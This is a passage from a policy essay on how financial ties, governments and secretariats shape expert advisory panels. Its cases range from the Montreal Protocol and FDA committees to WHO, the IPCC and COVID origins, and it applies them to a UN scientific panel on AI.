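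Reviewers can check some of this. Suppose a model rejects 10,000 papers as irrelevant, and reviewers read a random 300 of them. If they find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1%. That still allows almost 100 wrongly rejected papers, which could all be about the same company. So reviewers should also read every rejected paper about the model's maker, or repeat the screening with a rival's model. For confidential material, they could run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, even if it is less capable.

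### The Montreal Protocol's technology panel

Companies also have practical knowledge that isn't in any document, such as which safety measures work in a real product and what they cost. The best precedent for using this knowledge is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty requires governments to review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises on which uses of the chemicals can end, how soon and at what cost.

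Committees of specialists do most of the panel's work, each on one group of uses, such as refrigeration, foams or fire protection. Many members work for companies that make or use the chemicals or their substitutes, and others are academics, officials and consultants. Members serve in a personal capacity, though employers often pay for their time. Each committee gathers what its members know about each substitute, including whether it works, who already uses it and what it costs. The panel combines the committees' findings into reports for governments, which then negotiate the controls. Governments edit the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they don't do this with the panel's reports.

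The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1989 the first technology assessment found that a cut of at least 95% by 2000 was feasible. Governments agreed the next year to phase these chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Those countries largely met it, with exemptions for a few uses such as asthma inhalers. If anything, the 1989 experts had been too cautious. Much stronger scientific evidence also contributed to the faster phase-out, as did the 1988 announcement by DuPont, the largest producer, that it would stop making CFCs.

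Practitioners knew things that outside scientists would have struggled to find out. Electronics companies used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and their engineers found that they could replace it with water-based cleaners or use a different soldering process that made cleaning unnecessary. Fire-protection specialists knew that much of the halon gas in extinguishing systems escaped during tests, training and accidental discharges. Users could therefore cut emissions a lot before anyone found a perfect substitute.

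In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that companies' experts took part because they benefited, partly by learning how to solve their own technical problems. Rivalry kept them fairly honest, because a company that claimed it couldn't do without a chemical might be sitting beside a competitor that had already done so, or one that hoped to sell a replacement. Companies that used CFCs also often had little reason to protect the companies that made them.

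The committees also dealt with narrow questions, such as whether a factory could clean circuit boards without a particular solvent. Engineers can test this, and they will usually agree on the result whoever employs them. They would have found it much harder to agree on how much damage to the ozone layer was acceptable, which the treaty left to governments.

Rivalry between companies gave less protection when they wanted the same thing. Chemical producers promoted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to phase those down too. The ozone committees focused mainly on how to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which made it easier to overlook a different kind of harm, so they had not necessarily been captured.

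The worst conflicts arose over methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops. Rich countries were due to phase it out by 2005, but governments could request exemptions for "critical uses" if farmers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and going without the gas would seriously disrupt their markets. One of the panel's committees reviewed the requests and recommended how much to allow. Some of its members had ties to users of the gas, and others to suppliers of alternatives.

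Whether an alternative is economically feasible depends on local soil, pests, yields and prices, and much of the evidence on these came from growers who wanted to keep using the gas. Unlike the electronics companies, growers could often expect to lose money by switching. For 2005, governments granted the United States exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. They also revised the committee's working procedures in 2004. The exemptions shrank steadily, and the last American ones covered 2016. Some growers probably needed more time, so the size of the early exemptions doesn't prove capture. But it suggests that practitioners are less reliable judges when the question is whether they can afford to stop.

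An AI authority could copy the parts of this system that worked. It could ask engineers from rival developers how quickly a company can revoke an AI agent's passwords, or whether it can record everything its agents do during training. If one company said a measure was impossible and another was already using it, the authority would learn that the measure was feasible. Cotra notes that AI companies find it socially and legally hard to share such details privately with competitors, so some might welcome an official forum for it.

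It would be a mistake to let AI developers' own engineers decide whether frontier models are safe enough to release. The few leading developers would all lose from a rule that slowed the whole industry. The ozone committees could draw on companies that made money from replacing CFCs, but nobody sells a substitute for a frontier model that a developer decides not to build. Banks, hospitals and security firms that are harmed by AI failures would bring some opposing interests to a committee, although many of them also want more capable models.

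## How financial ties to industry affect expert advice

Engineers from rival companies can keep one another fairly honest, as they did on the ozone committees. But many advisers have ties to only one company, and others rely on research that a company paid for. The best measurements of how this affects advice come from medicine, because drug companies fund many trials of their own products and pay many of the doctors who advise on those products.

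An expert who takes a company's money may disclose it, and even one who hides it may give the same advice they would have given without it. Critics often prove that a company paid an expert and then assume that the payment changed the outcome.

### Company-funded research

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled the research on whether clinical studies favour their sponsors' products. Their review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, included 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

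Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the interval was too wide (0.64 to 2.93) to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

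The sponsored studies' methods for assigning patients to treatments, following them up and reporting all the planned outcomes were about as good as those of the other studies. Their blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got which treatment, was better. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A reader who graded each study with a standard checklist would have missed the bias.

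A company can run its trials well and still get favorable published results by testing its drug against a weak alternative or publishing only the trials that went well. Some of the difference may be innocent, since a company has little reason to pay for a large trial unless it expects the product to work. The review can't fully separate these explanations.

The pattern also appears in more recent and more influential research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures may be higher than for trials in general, because doctors probably cite successful trials more. However, advisers are most likely to have read these highly cited trials.

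Company-sponsored research could mislead even an adviser with no ties to industry. As a rough example, suppose companies sponsor 80 of the 100 studies of a product, and that sponsored studies favour it about 64% of the time while independent studies favour it 50% of the time. The adviser would count about 61 favourable studies, compared with 50 if all the studies were independent, and would honestly report that most of the evidence is positive.

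These numbers are for drugs and devices, and the effect in AI could be larger or smaller. It is probably not much smaller, because AI developers largely design the tests of their own models, while drug companies usually have to register their trials and show the data to a regulator.

### How drug advisers vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members who had financial interests in the drug's sponsor with members who had no ties to any affected company.

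It reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a chance, assuming that a member with no ties would vote for the sponsor 60% of the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
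| None | 1 | | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

The advisory-board result is striking, but its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 15, so the real effect could be modest or very large.

The difference between having ties to one company and having ties to several is also less certain than it looks. The study found a significant difference between sponsor-only members and untied members, and no significant difference between members with several ties and untied members, but this doesn't show that the two tied groups differ from each other. The logarithms of the two odds ratios are about 0.40 and 0.15, and their standard errors, worked back from the p-values, are about 0.18 and 0.21. The gap is 0.25, with a standard error of roughly √(0.18² + 0.21²),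 or 0.28, so it could easily be chance.

The votes also don't prove that money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug. They may also know more about it than anyone else on the committee. For this reason, *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on the same FDA committees, tried to estimate each member's skill and bias separately.

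*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper suggesting that these ties seldom change what a committee decides. Both findings could be true. If ten members of an 11-member committee each independently have a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor, they will split evenly about 20% of the time, leaving the last member to decide. If a financial tie raises that member's chance of voting for the sponsor from 60% to 69%, it changes the outcome in less than 2% of cases.

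But members also talk before they vote, and the FDA regards their contribution to the discussion as their main impact. A panel that writes a report by consensus may never vote, and one persuasive member who drafts a chapter could have much more influence there than one voter in 11.

Some advisers are tied to industry through organisations it funds. FDA committees include patients and consumers who are supposed to speak for the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one such representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the representative's group received money from the company whose drug was under review.

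Many of the representatives did not mention these groups at the meetings. The FDA's disclosure form gives them little help, because the section that covers such relationships, "Other Involvements", takes up only about 2% of it. Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common the ties were, but not whether they affected votes. Still, an authority should ask who funds the charities and campaigners it adds to a panel to balance industry members.

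### One company or several

There are good reasons to expect ties to one company to be worse than ties to several, though the FDA figures don't settle this. An adviser who works for five companies has less to lose by annoying one of them. A company may keep an expert to itself because it likes the expert's views, whereas companies that compete for the same expert are probably after knowledge. An adviser with several clients may also have interests that partly cancel out, since a decision that helps one client can hurt another.

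Whether an adviser's financial ties to different companies cancel out depends on the question being decided. The adviser's total financial interest in a decision is the sum, over all the companies involved, of the adviser's stake in each company multiplied by the decision's value to that company, which is negative if the decision would hurt it.

Financial ties to two companies instead of one can make an adviser more neutral about one company's product but more biased about a rule that affects both. Suppose one adviser has a stake of 1 in company A, and another has a stake of 1 in each of companies A and B. If approving A's product is worth 10 to A and costs B 6, the first adviser's interest in approval is 10 and the second's is 10 − 6 = 4. If a safety rule costs each company 8, the first adviser's interest in adopting it is −8 and the second's is −16.

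An expert who consults for several frontier AI developers might therefore judge one developer's model fairly but still be a poor choice to advise on whether they should all need a licence. AI companies also sometimes invest in their competitors, as Google has in Anthropic.

Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike", and that simply counting them would exclude some good advisers along with the bad. That seems right, but it means more work for an authority, whose officials have to look at what each company stands to gain from the particular question.

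### WHO's influenza advisers

The dispute over the World Health Organization's advisers in the 2009 influenza pandemic shows how hard it is to show that a financial tie affected expert advice. The *British Medical Journal* published its charges in *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), a joint investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The best-documented ones concerned guidance that WHO had published years before the pandemic.

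Fred Hayden, an influenza expert, wrote the part on antivirals in WHO's 2004 guidelines on vaccines and antiviral drugs. He confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. He wrote that countries considering antivirals would need to stockpile them. The experts who wrote the parts on vaccines and on pandemics had also received money from drug companies.

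None of the three seems to have hidden their industry ties from WHO. Hayden said that participants had filled in declarations of interest, and the other two had disclosed their ties in medical journals. But WHO published the guidelines without mentioning these ties, and the office of its director-general, Margaret Chan, refused to release the declarations. WHO had also prepared its 1999 pandemic plan with a group of influenza scientists without telling readers that Roche and other manufacturers fully funded the group.

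Roche had also paid for some of the evidence. Hayden was a main author on a study it sponsored, which claimed that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions by 60%. Cochrane's reviewers were later unable to verify the figure. But we can't tell whether an author without ties would have written different guidance. Governments feared a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, and expected vaccine to be scarce.

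The charge that drew the most attention has held up less well. Many governments had vaccine contracts that would take effect once WHO declared a pandemic, which it did on 11 June 2009. Cohen and Carter asked whether manufacturers had supporters on the secret Emergency Committee who pushed for the declaration. They identified one member, Arnold Monto, who had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine maker GlaxoSmithKline in 2009. But the United States, Britain, France and Canada had ordered large amounts of vaccine well before the declaration. Cohen and Carter conceded this when *Nature* challenged them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO director replies to BMJ critique of pandemic actions*.

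Chan insisted that commercial interests had not entered her decision "for one second", as Mara (2010) reported in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*. The formal review, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine, provided better evidence. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the review committee's report, describes how the committee read WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and drug-company representatives.

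They found no evidence of commercial influence. They also noted that WHO had delayed the declaration until the virus was undeniably spreading within several regions, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to enrich manufacturers. They thought critics had overlooked a simpler explanation, that public-health officials prefer to err on the side of safety.

But the reviewers also found that WHO lacked a sufficiently robust or open procedure for handling conflicts of interest. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser to it had declared potential conflicts. WHO judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, and it did not publish the declarations until August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. WHO had also changed online descriptions of what a pandemic was without explaining why, and it had consulted only some of the committee before one important increase in the alert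 level.

The review had weaknesses. John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, was at first a member of the group reviewing its work, though he later resigned and gave evidence to the group. The reviewers also could not force drug companies to hand over their files. Some advisers had ties to industry, and WHO failed to disclose them properly. Those ties are still suspected of influencing the 2009 declaration, but there is decent evidence against this. There is more room for doubt about the 2004 guidelines, because the review dealt mainly with WHO's response to the pandemic.

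### Tobacco companies and WHO

American lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of confidential documents, so investigators could read what the companies had planned. WHO appointed four experts to go through the files in October 1999, under the Swiss scientist Thomas Zeltner. They reported in WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) that companies had worked for many years to subvert WHO's efforts to reduce smoking. The companies' methods included these:

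- They paid WHO consultants and advisers for information or services.
- They hired former WHO officials, or promised jobs to current ones.
- They secretly paid for speakers at WHO conferences and held scientific meetings while concealing their own role.
- They contacted scientists working on WHO studies in order to influence the results.
- They pressed other UN agencies to resist tobacco control, and persuaded representatives of developing countries that it was a rich-world concern.

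The tobacco industry used several of these methods together against one study, in which WHO's cancer agency investigated whether second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke study* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) traces the campaign through the companies' documents. Philip Morris led an effort to fund competing research, influence press coverage and head off new restrictions on smoking. The study cost about $2 million over ten years, and Philip Morris planned to spend that much in a single year opposing it.

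The study estimated that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by 16%, but it was too small to rule out chance. In 1998, newspapers reported that WHO had found no link. The companies had not needed to corrupt the scientists, because an uncertain result was useful enough to them.

The evidence about some intermediaries is weaker. The International Life Sciences Institute, an industry-backed scientific body, worked with WHO as a non-governmental organisation. It had received $40,000 from a Philip Morris vice-president in 1993, and a representative of another tobacco company, R J Reynolds, had joined one of its "independent" scientific committees. In *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies*, a WHO director called the institute's activities "highly suggestive" of an attempt to undermine tobacco control, which falls short of proof.

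Overall, though, this case comes much closer than the influenza one to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The companies' own papers show what they intended and what they did, but the effect is harder to establish. Zeltner's committee thought it reasonable to believe that the campaign had caused significant harm, but acknowledged that it might never be possible to count the lives affected. Staff who write to their bosses about a lobbying campaign also have a reason to exaggerate its success. One company's spokeswoman told CBS News that she did not understand what the inquiry was meant to achieve.

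The tobacco inquiry is also a reason to put less weight on the influenza review. A search of only WHO's files in 1990 would probably have found little sign of the tobacco campaign, because the companies worked through front groups and consultants who concealed the connection. Finding no evidence in an organisation's own records is reassuring about casual influence, but much less so about influence that a company is trying to hide.

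### How companies influence AI policy

No court has opened AI companies' files on a comparable scale, so research on the companies' influence relies mostly on what people say they have seen. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, steering attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, often gained by funding it, and nine mentioned companies' control over information.

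The interviewees worried mainly that the United States would end up with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. These are the informed opinions of a small group, given before most of today's institutions existed, and they can't show how often companies succeeded. But the ranking is plausible, and it suggests that looking for bribed advisers would miss most of the influence, because a company that gets a panel to ask a convenient question has less need to interfere with the answer.

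Companies now have more formal ways to take part in the discussion. Some host outside evaluators on terms they help to set. In July 2026, the UN and its telecommunications agency convened an AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwandan president Paul Kagame. Common Dreams, citing Axios, lists Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic among the other members.

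The commission is separate from the UN AI Panel, and its members' jobs are publicly known, so governments can discount its advice accordingly. They would find it harder to discount the same views from a body they regarded as purely scientific.

### The UN AI Panel's members and donors

Oweke counts four of the panel's 40 members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The United Nations lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, and Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist and a professor at Stanford.

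A broader definition of industry ties would include more members. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI. Román Orús co-founded the quantum and AI company Multiverse Computing, and at least two other members run or co-founded smaller technology firms. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business, although he now directs a Chinese research laboratory. Professors may also have shares, grants or consulting work that a one-paragraph biography leaves out.

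When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the list of members in February, he said they would all serve independently of any government, company or institution, Dawn reported in *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). That describes their duty, but a member's salary still matters when they serve in a personal capacity. Employment is also a stronger tie than a seat on an advisory board, which was the strongest tie in the FDA study. The United Nations requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the panel did not publish individual declarations with its July report. The panel's leaders have to write its procedures themselves, including the rules for handling conflicts.

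The panel's money comes from three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the founder of eBay finances. In their July critique, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel had named these donors without stating the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support was in cash. They added, correctly, that this was "not evidence of capture". They also disclosed that one of them had sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and that the website that published the critique has received money from the Omidyar Network.

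The dispute intensified on 25 September, four days after the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

Such ties don't show that the panel's work is wrong, and in this case it is unclear which way they would bias it. A donor with a financial stake in OpenAI would presumably want a gentle report about the company, while a donor who gave because of worries about dangerous AI might welcome an alarming one.

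The panel criticized developers in July and OpenAI in September, which suggests that AI companies don't control it. But employees of Google DeepMind and Meta would have had little reason to object to criticism of OpenAI, a competitor. Microsoft, by contrast, has invested heavily in OpenAI. The critics who wanted the brief to say more about OpenAI's legal liability were asking for a conclusion that could be expensive for every developer, including those that employ panel members.

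An industry tie might produce that omission, but one would also expect it from a panel with many computer scientists and few lawyers. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know who drafted the relevant passages, what interests they had declared, and whether the panel had dropped stronger wording.

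## How governments and secretariats influence expert advice

Governments can often influence an expert panel openly because the panel's rules give them a say, whereas a company usually has to use money, jobs or information. Secretariat staff rarely have a formal say, but they see the drafts and arrange the meetings.

### What a government can do

Governments can first influence expert advice before the work starts, when they help to decide what the experts will study. The General Assembly's ban on military topics, for example, led the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to leave the military side of chemical and biological misuse out of its July report.

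Governments also make requests. At the June briefing recorded by UN Transcripts, India asked the panel to give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks, and the European Union suggested nine topics for thematic briefs. Several delegations asked for recommendations. Bengio replied that making them was not the panel's role and would quickly politicise it. But the panel wrote in July that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so such requests could influence its work more in future.

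Governments can also choose who leads an expert body. In 2001 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could get Robert Watson, the IPCC's chair, replaced. The Bush administration did not renominate Watson, and in 2002 the member governments elected Rajendra Pachauri of India by 76 votes to 49. The memo doesn't prove that ExxonMobil caused Watson's replacement, since many governments wanted a chair from a developing country anyway.

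Withdrawing funding has had mixed results. When the United States stopped paying into the IPCC's budget in 2017, other governments raised their contributions. A cut aimed at particular staff is harder to offset quickly. In February 2025 NASA ended its contract for the unit that supports the IPCC's working group on limiting climate change, and the American scientist who co-chairs the group missed a plenary meeting in China.

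For AI, governments may influence expert advice most by controlling access to models and computing power. The UN AI Panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. A government that can do this could presumably also keep foreign evaluators from accessing a model.

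Finally, a government can leave the expert body, as the United States did when it announced its withdrawal from the IPCC in January 2026. Threatening to leave probably gives a government more influence than leaving, because a government that has left can no longer object to sentences in the reports. A country's scientists may still take part after it leaves. When the US government declined to nominate IPCC authors in 2025, a group of American universities put people forward instead.

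### How governments approve an IPCC summary

The IPCC gives governments more control over the wording of a scientific text than almost any other expert body. The process works as follows:

1. The member governments agree on the report's outline before the authors begin.
2. The authors write the chapters and revise them after comments from outside experts and governments.
3. The authors draft a much shorter Summary for Policymakers, and governments send written comments on it.
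4. Delegates and authors meet for about a week and go through the summary line by line. The authors explain the evidence behind each statement.
5. If delegates can't agree on a passage, a smaller group of governments and authors tries to find new wording.
6. The authors check each change against the chapters and may refuse one that the science does not support.
7. Governments accept the full report without editing it line by line.

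The authors' right to refuse protects the summary much better against false statements than against omissions. They can stop a government from inserting a claim that the chapters contradict, but they can't make governments accept a true sentence, so an accurate summary can still leave out something important.

Governments approve IPCC text by consensus. The rules allow them to record differing views if consensus fails, but in practice a single determined delegation can hold up a sentence until the others change it or give up. Even rare objections add up when everyone has to agree. If 100 governments attend and each independently has a 1% chance of rejecting a sentence, the chance that none rejects it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Compromise wording does rescue many sentences.

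### What governments cut in 2014

The best-known example is the 2014 summary on limiting climate change. Governments approved it in Berlin after an all-night session, according to *UN climate report balances science and politics* (Ritter, 2014). The authors' draft included graphs of trends in greenhouse gas emissions. Developing countries feared that the graphs would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should pay for climate action, according to newspaper reports cited by The Third Pole. Governments deleted the graphs from the summary, but the full report still includes them.

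Governments also removed almost 75% of the text in the section on international cooperation, including nearly all the explanations and examples, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the work on that chapter. In some cases one or two countries were enough to get a sentence removed. Stavins said, in remarks quoted by Carbon Brief, that governments sometimes insisted on changes "on purely political, as opposed to scientific bases".

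This was a loss, because far more officials read the summary than the chapters. But the objections to the graphs weren't simply hostile to science, since two accurate graphs can draw attention to different countries. A graph that groups countries by current income draws attention to fast-growing emissions in places like China, while one based on emissions since the Industrial Revolution draws attention to Europe and the United States. *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014), written by three of the report's authors, makes a similar point.

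*A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts and found that summaries tended to get longer during approval, as delegates asked for clarification and detail. The Berlin cuts therefore look unusual. But a word count can't show whether an added qualification makes a finding more accurate or only weaker. *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) followed the approval of the 2014 synthesis report, which combined the findings of all three working groups, and treated the result as a consensus that governments and experts negotiated together.

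Governments can also block one another's additions. When they approved the next synthesis report, in 2023, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. This is weaker evidence of interference than the Berlin deletions, because a government, not the report's authors, had proposed the line.

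### Why governments might still be given a say

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that a government can't easily disown a text it has agreed to, and there is some evidence for this. In October 2018 governments approved a summary stating that, to keep warming to about 1.5°C, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. In 2021 nearly every government in the world endorsed that figure in the Glasgow Climate Pact. Negotiators didn't have to settle the number before discussing who should make the cuts.

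But approving a report does not firmly commit governments to it. Two months after the 2018 session, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the same report and would agree only to "note" it.

So government approval seems to make scientific findings harder to dispute in later negotiations, but also to weaken the summary's content. That may be a reasonable trade for a report that governments will use for years, but it is a worse one for AI, where findings go out of date quickly.

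### The WHO-China study of the origins of COVID-19

IPCC reports rely mostly on published research, so governments can shorten the summary but can't hide the evidence. China had much more control over the study of where COVID-19 came from because most of the evidence was in China.

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked the organisation to look for the source of the COVID-19 virus. Over the following months WHO and China negotiated terms under which Chinese scientists would do much of the early work and both parties would have to agree on the international team's members. The joint group had 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. One of the international experts, Peter Daszak, ran an American organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of suspicions about a leak.

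The group worked together in Wuhan for four weeks from January 2021, though the international members spent the first two in quarantine. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said they had asked for the raw data on 174 early cases and received only a summary. In March the group reported that the virus had probably reached humans from bats through another animal. It judged that the virus could also have reached humans through frozen food, an explanation Chinese officials had promoted, and called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely".

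WHO's director-general, Tedros, said on the day of publication that the group had not examined the laboratory explanation thoroughly enough. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, complained about delays and missing data. That August, Peter Ben Embarek, who had led the international members, told a Danish documentary that their Chinese colleagues had at first opposed any mention of a laboratory leak. They eventually agreed to mention it on the condition that the report did not recommend specific studies of it.

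WHO then set up a new group of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. In June 2025 it concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested that the virus had spread to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But it could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or enough information about the Wuhan laboratories. This group also had disagreements, and one member resigned while three others asked WHO to take their names off the report.

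Both groups thought an animal origin was most likely. They differed mainly in how confidently they dismissed the alternative. China's control over access and membership helped make the first group more certain than the evidence justified, though it did not necessarily lead the group to a false conclusion. That control may also have hurt China, since other governments now have little reason to believe the first report even where it was right.

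### How the UN AI Panel keeps governments out

Governments do not approve the UN AI Panel's reports, and no plenary of member states sets its procedures. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and more involvement in nominating experts. Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries and so is not a neutral witness, writes that the global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

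A plenary would have given governments a way to put pressure on scientists, but it would also have given Burkina Faso the same formal standing as Germany. Rich countries already have informal influence through their universities, research budgets and donations, and this influence matters relatively more without a plenary.

The panel's own members, rather than governments, sign off on its report. Bengio told the General Assembly that each member could read the finished text and decide whether to support it. A member who refused could not stop publication, but the report would state their disagreement at the end. Nobody refused in July. Ressa added that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents.

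Governments lost some influence over the panel's report and had little time to absorb it. South Korea had asked to see it before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and the panel published it only five days before the meeting. IPCC delegates, by contrast, argue over every sentence of a summary before it comes out.

The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members, even though the panel kept governments out. Desmarais reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Inquirer.

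Part of this objection is mistaken, because the panel has no authority over AI. But worry about foreign influence isn't absurd. A plenary with a right of approval would have given the United States a formal way to resist that influence, though it would have given China and Russia the same power.

### The Oxford proposal

During the negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, with a council of 40 states beside a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The General Assembly would elect the states for three years, with seats for every region and an expectation that the leading AI countries would be included. The experts could not be current employees of governments or companies, or receive significant consulting pay from them.

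Morse and colleagues proposed that experts write the annual report and that their wording stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any state could footnote its dissent. They hoped that governments would pay more attention to a report they had helped approve, and that the process would not take years, as the IPCC's does. They pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which have governing bodies of 35 and 36 states.

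| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Scientists elected by governments | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Secretary-General proposes, the council approves |
| How governments can change the text | By consensus, if the authors agree | They can't | By a vote of 27 of the 40 council members |
| What one unhappy government can do | Hold up a sentence | Criticise the published report | Add a footnote |

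The Oxford plan would end the single-country veto that did so much damage in Berlin, but it would remove a protection that IPCC authors have. If 27 states voted for a change, they would overrule the experts, even if the new sentence contradicted the evidence.

That majority might not be hard to find. The bloc of 134 developing countries makes up about 69% of the UN's 193 members. If the council had the same proportions, the bloc would hold about 28 of its 40 seats. Its members would not always vote together, since China and India, for example, have very different interests from countries with no AI industry. But the bloc's potential majority may help explain why rich countries wanted no council at all.

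The council would also have to approve the whole report by a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could block it. They would lack the votes to delete a paragraph, but could threaten to reject the report unless the experts removed the paragraph themselves. A better version might let the council comment and add footnotes but not block publication, and let the experts refuse any change that the evidence did not support.

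### The secretariat

Governments also tried to limit the influence of the UN's own staff. According to Oweke, they wanted the UN to provide administrative and logistical help but were unwilling to make its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the secretariat. A negotiating paper from February 2025 would have placed the secretariat within the UN, working with its agencies (United Nations, 2025). By July, a draft called for support from across the UN system, including a working group of agencies concerned with AI (United Nations, 2025).

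The digital office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway. The panel's July report names 21 people who supported it, nine of whom work for that office, including its head, Amandeep Gill. Its staff handle coordination, logistics, communications and fundraising.

The United Nations says that the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work". The three drafting staff, who came from the United Nations University, answer to the panel on substance and to the university on administration. But they must follow the secretariat's timetable and share what they write with it. The report contains no similar assurance about the nine rapporteurs, who come from other UN bodies with their own interests in AI policy. UNESCO, for example, supplied three of them and promotes its own recommendation on the ethics of AI.

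These rules should stop an official from ordering the panel to change a finding, but they do less to prevent indirect influence, such as through drafting. Whoever writes the first draft of a paragraph decides which studies come first and whether a risk "may" or "will probably" occur. The panel's forty members are volunteers with other jobs, and they will challenge the sentences they care about but let many others through.

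Schedules can have a similar effect. The people who arrange meetings can affect which subjects get a long discussion and which get ten minutes at the end, even if they don't intend to favour one side.

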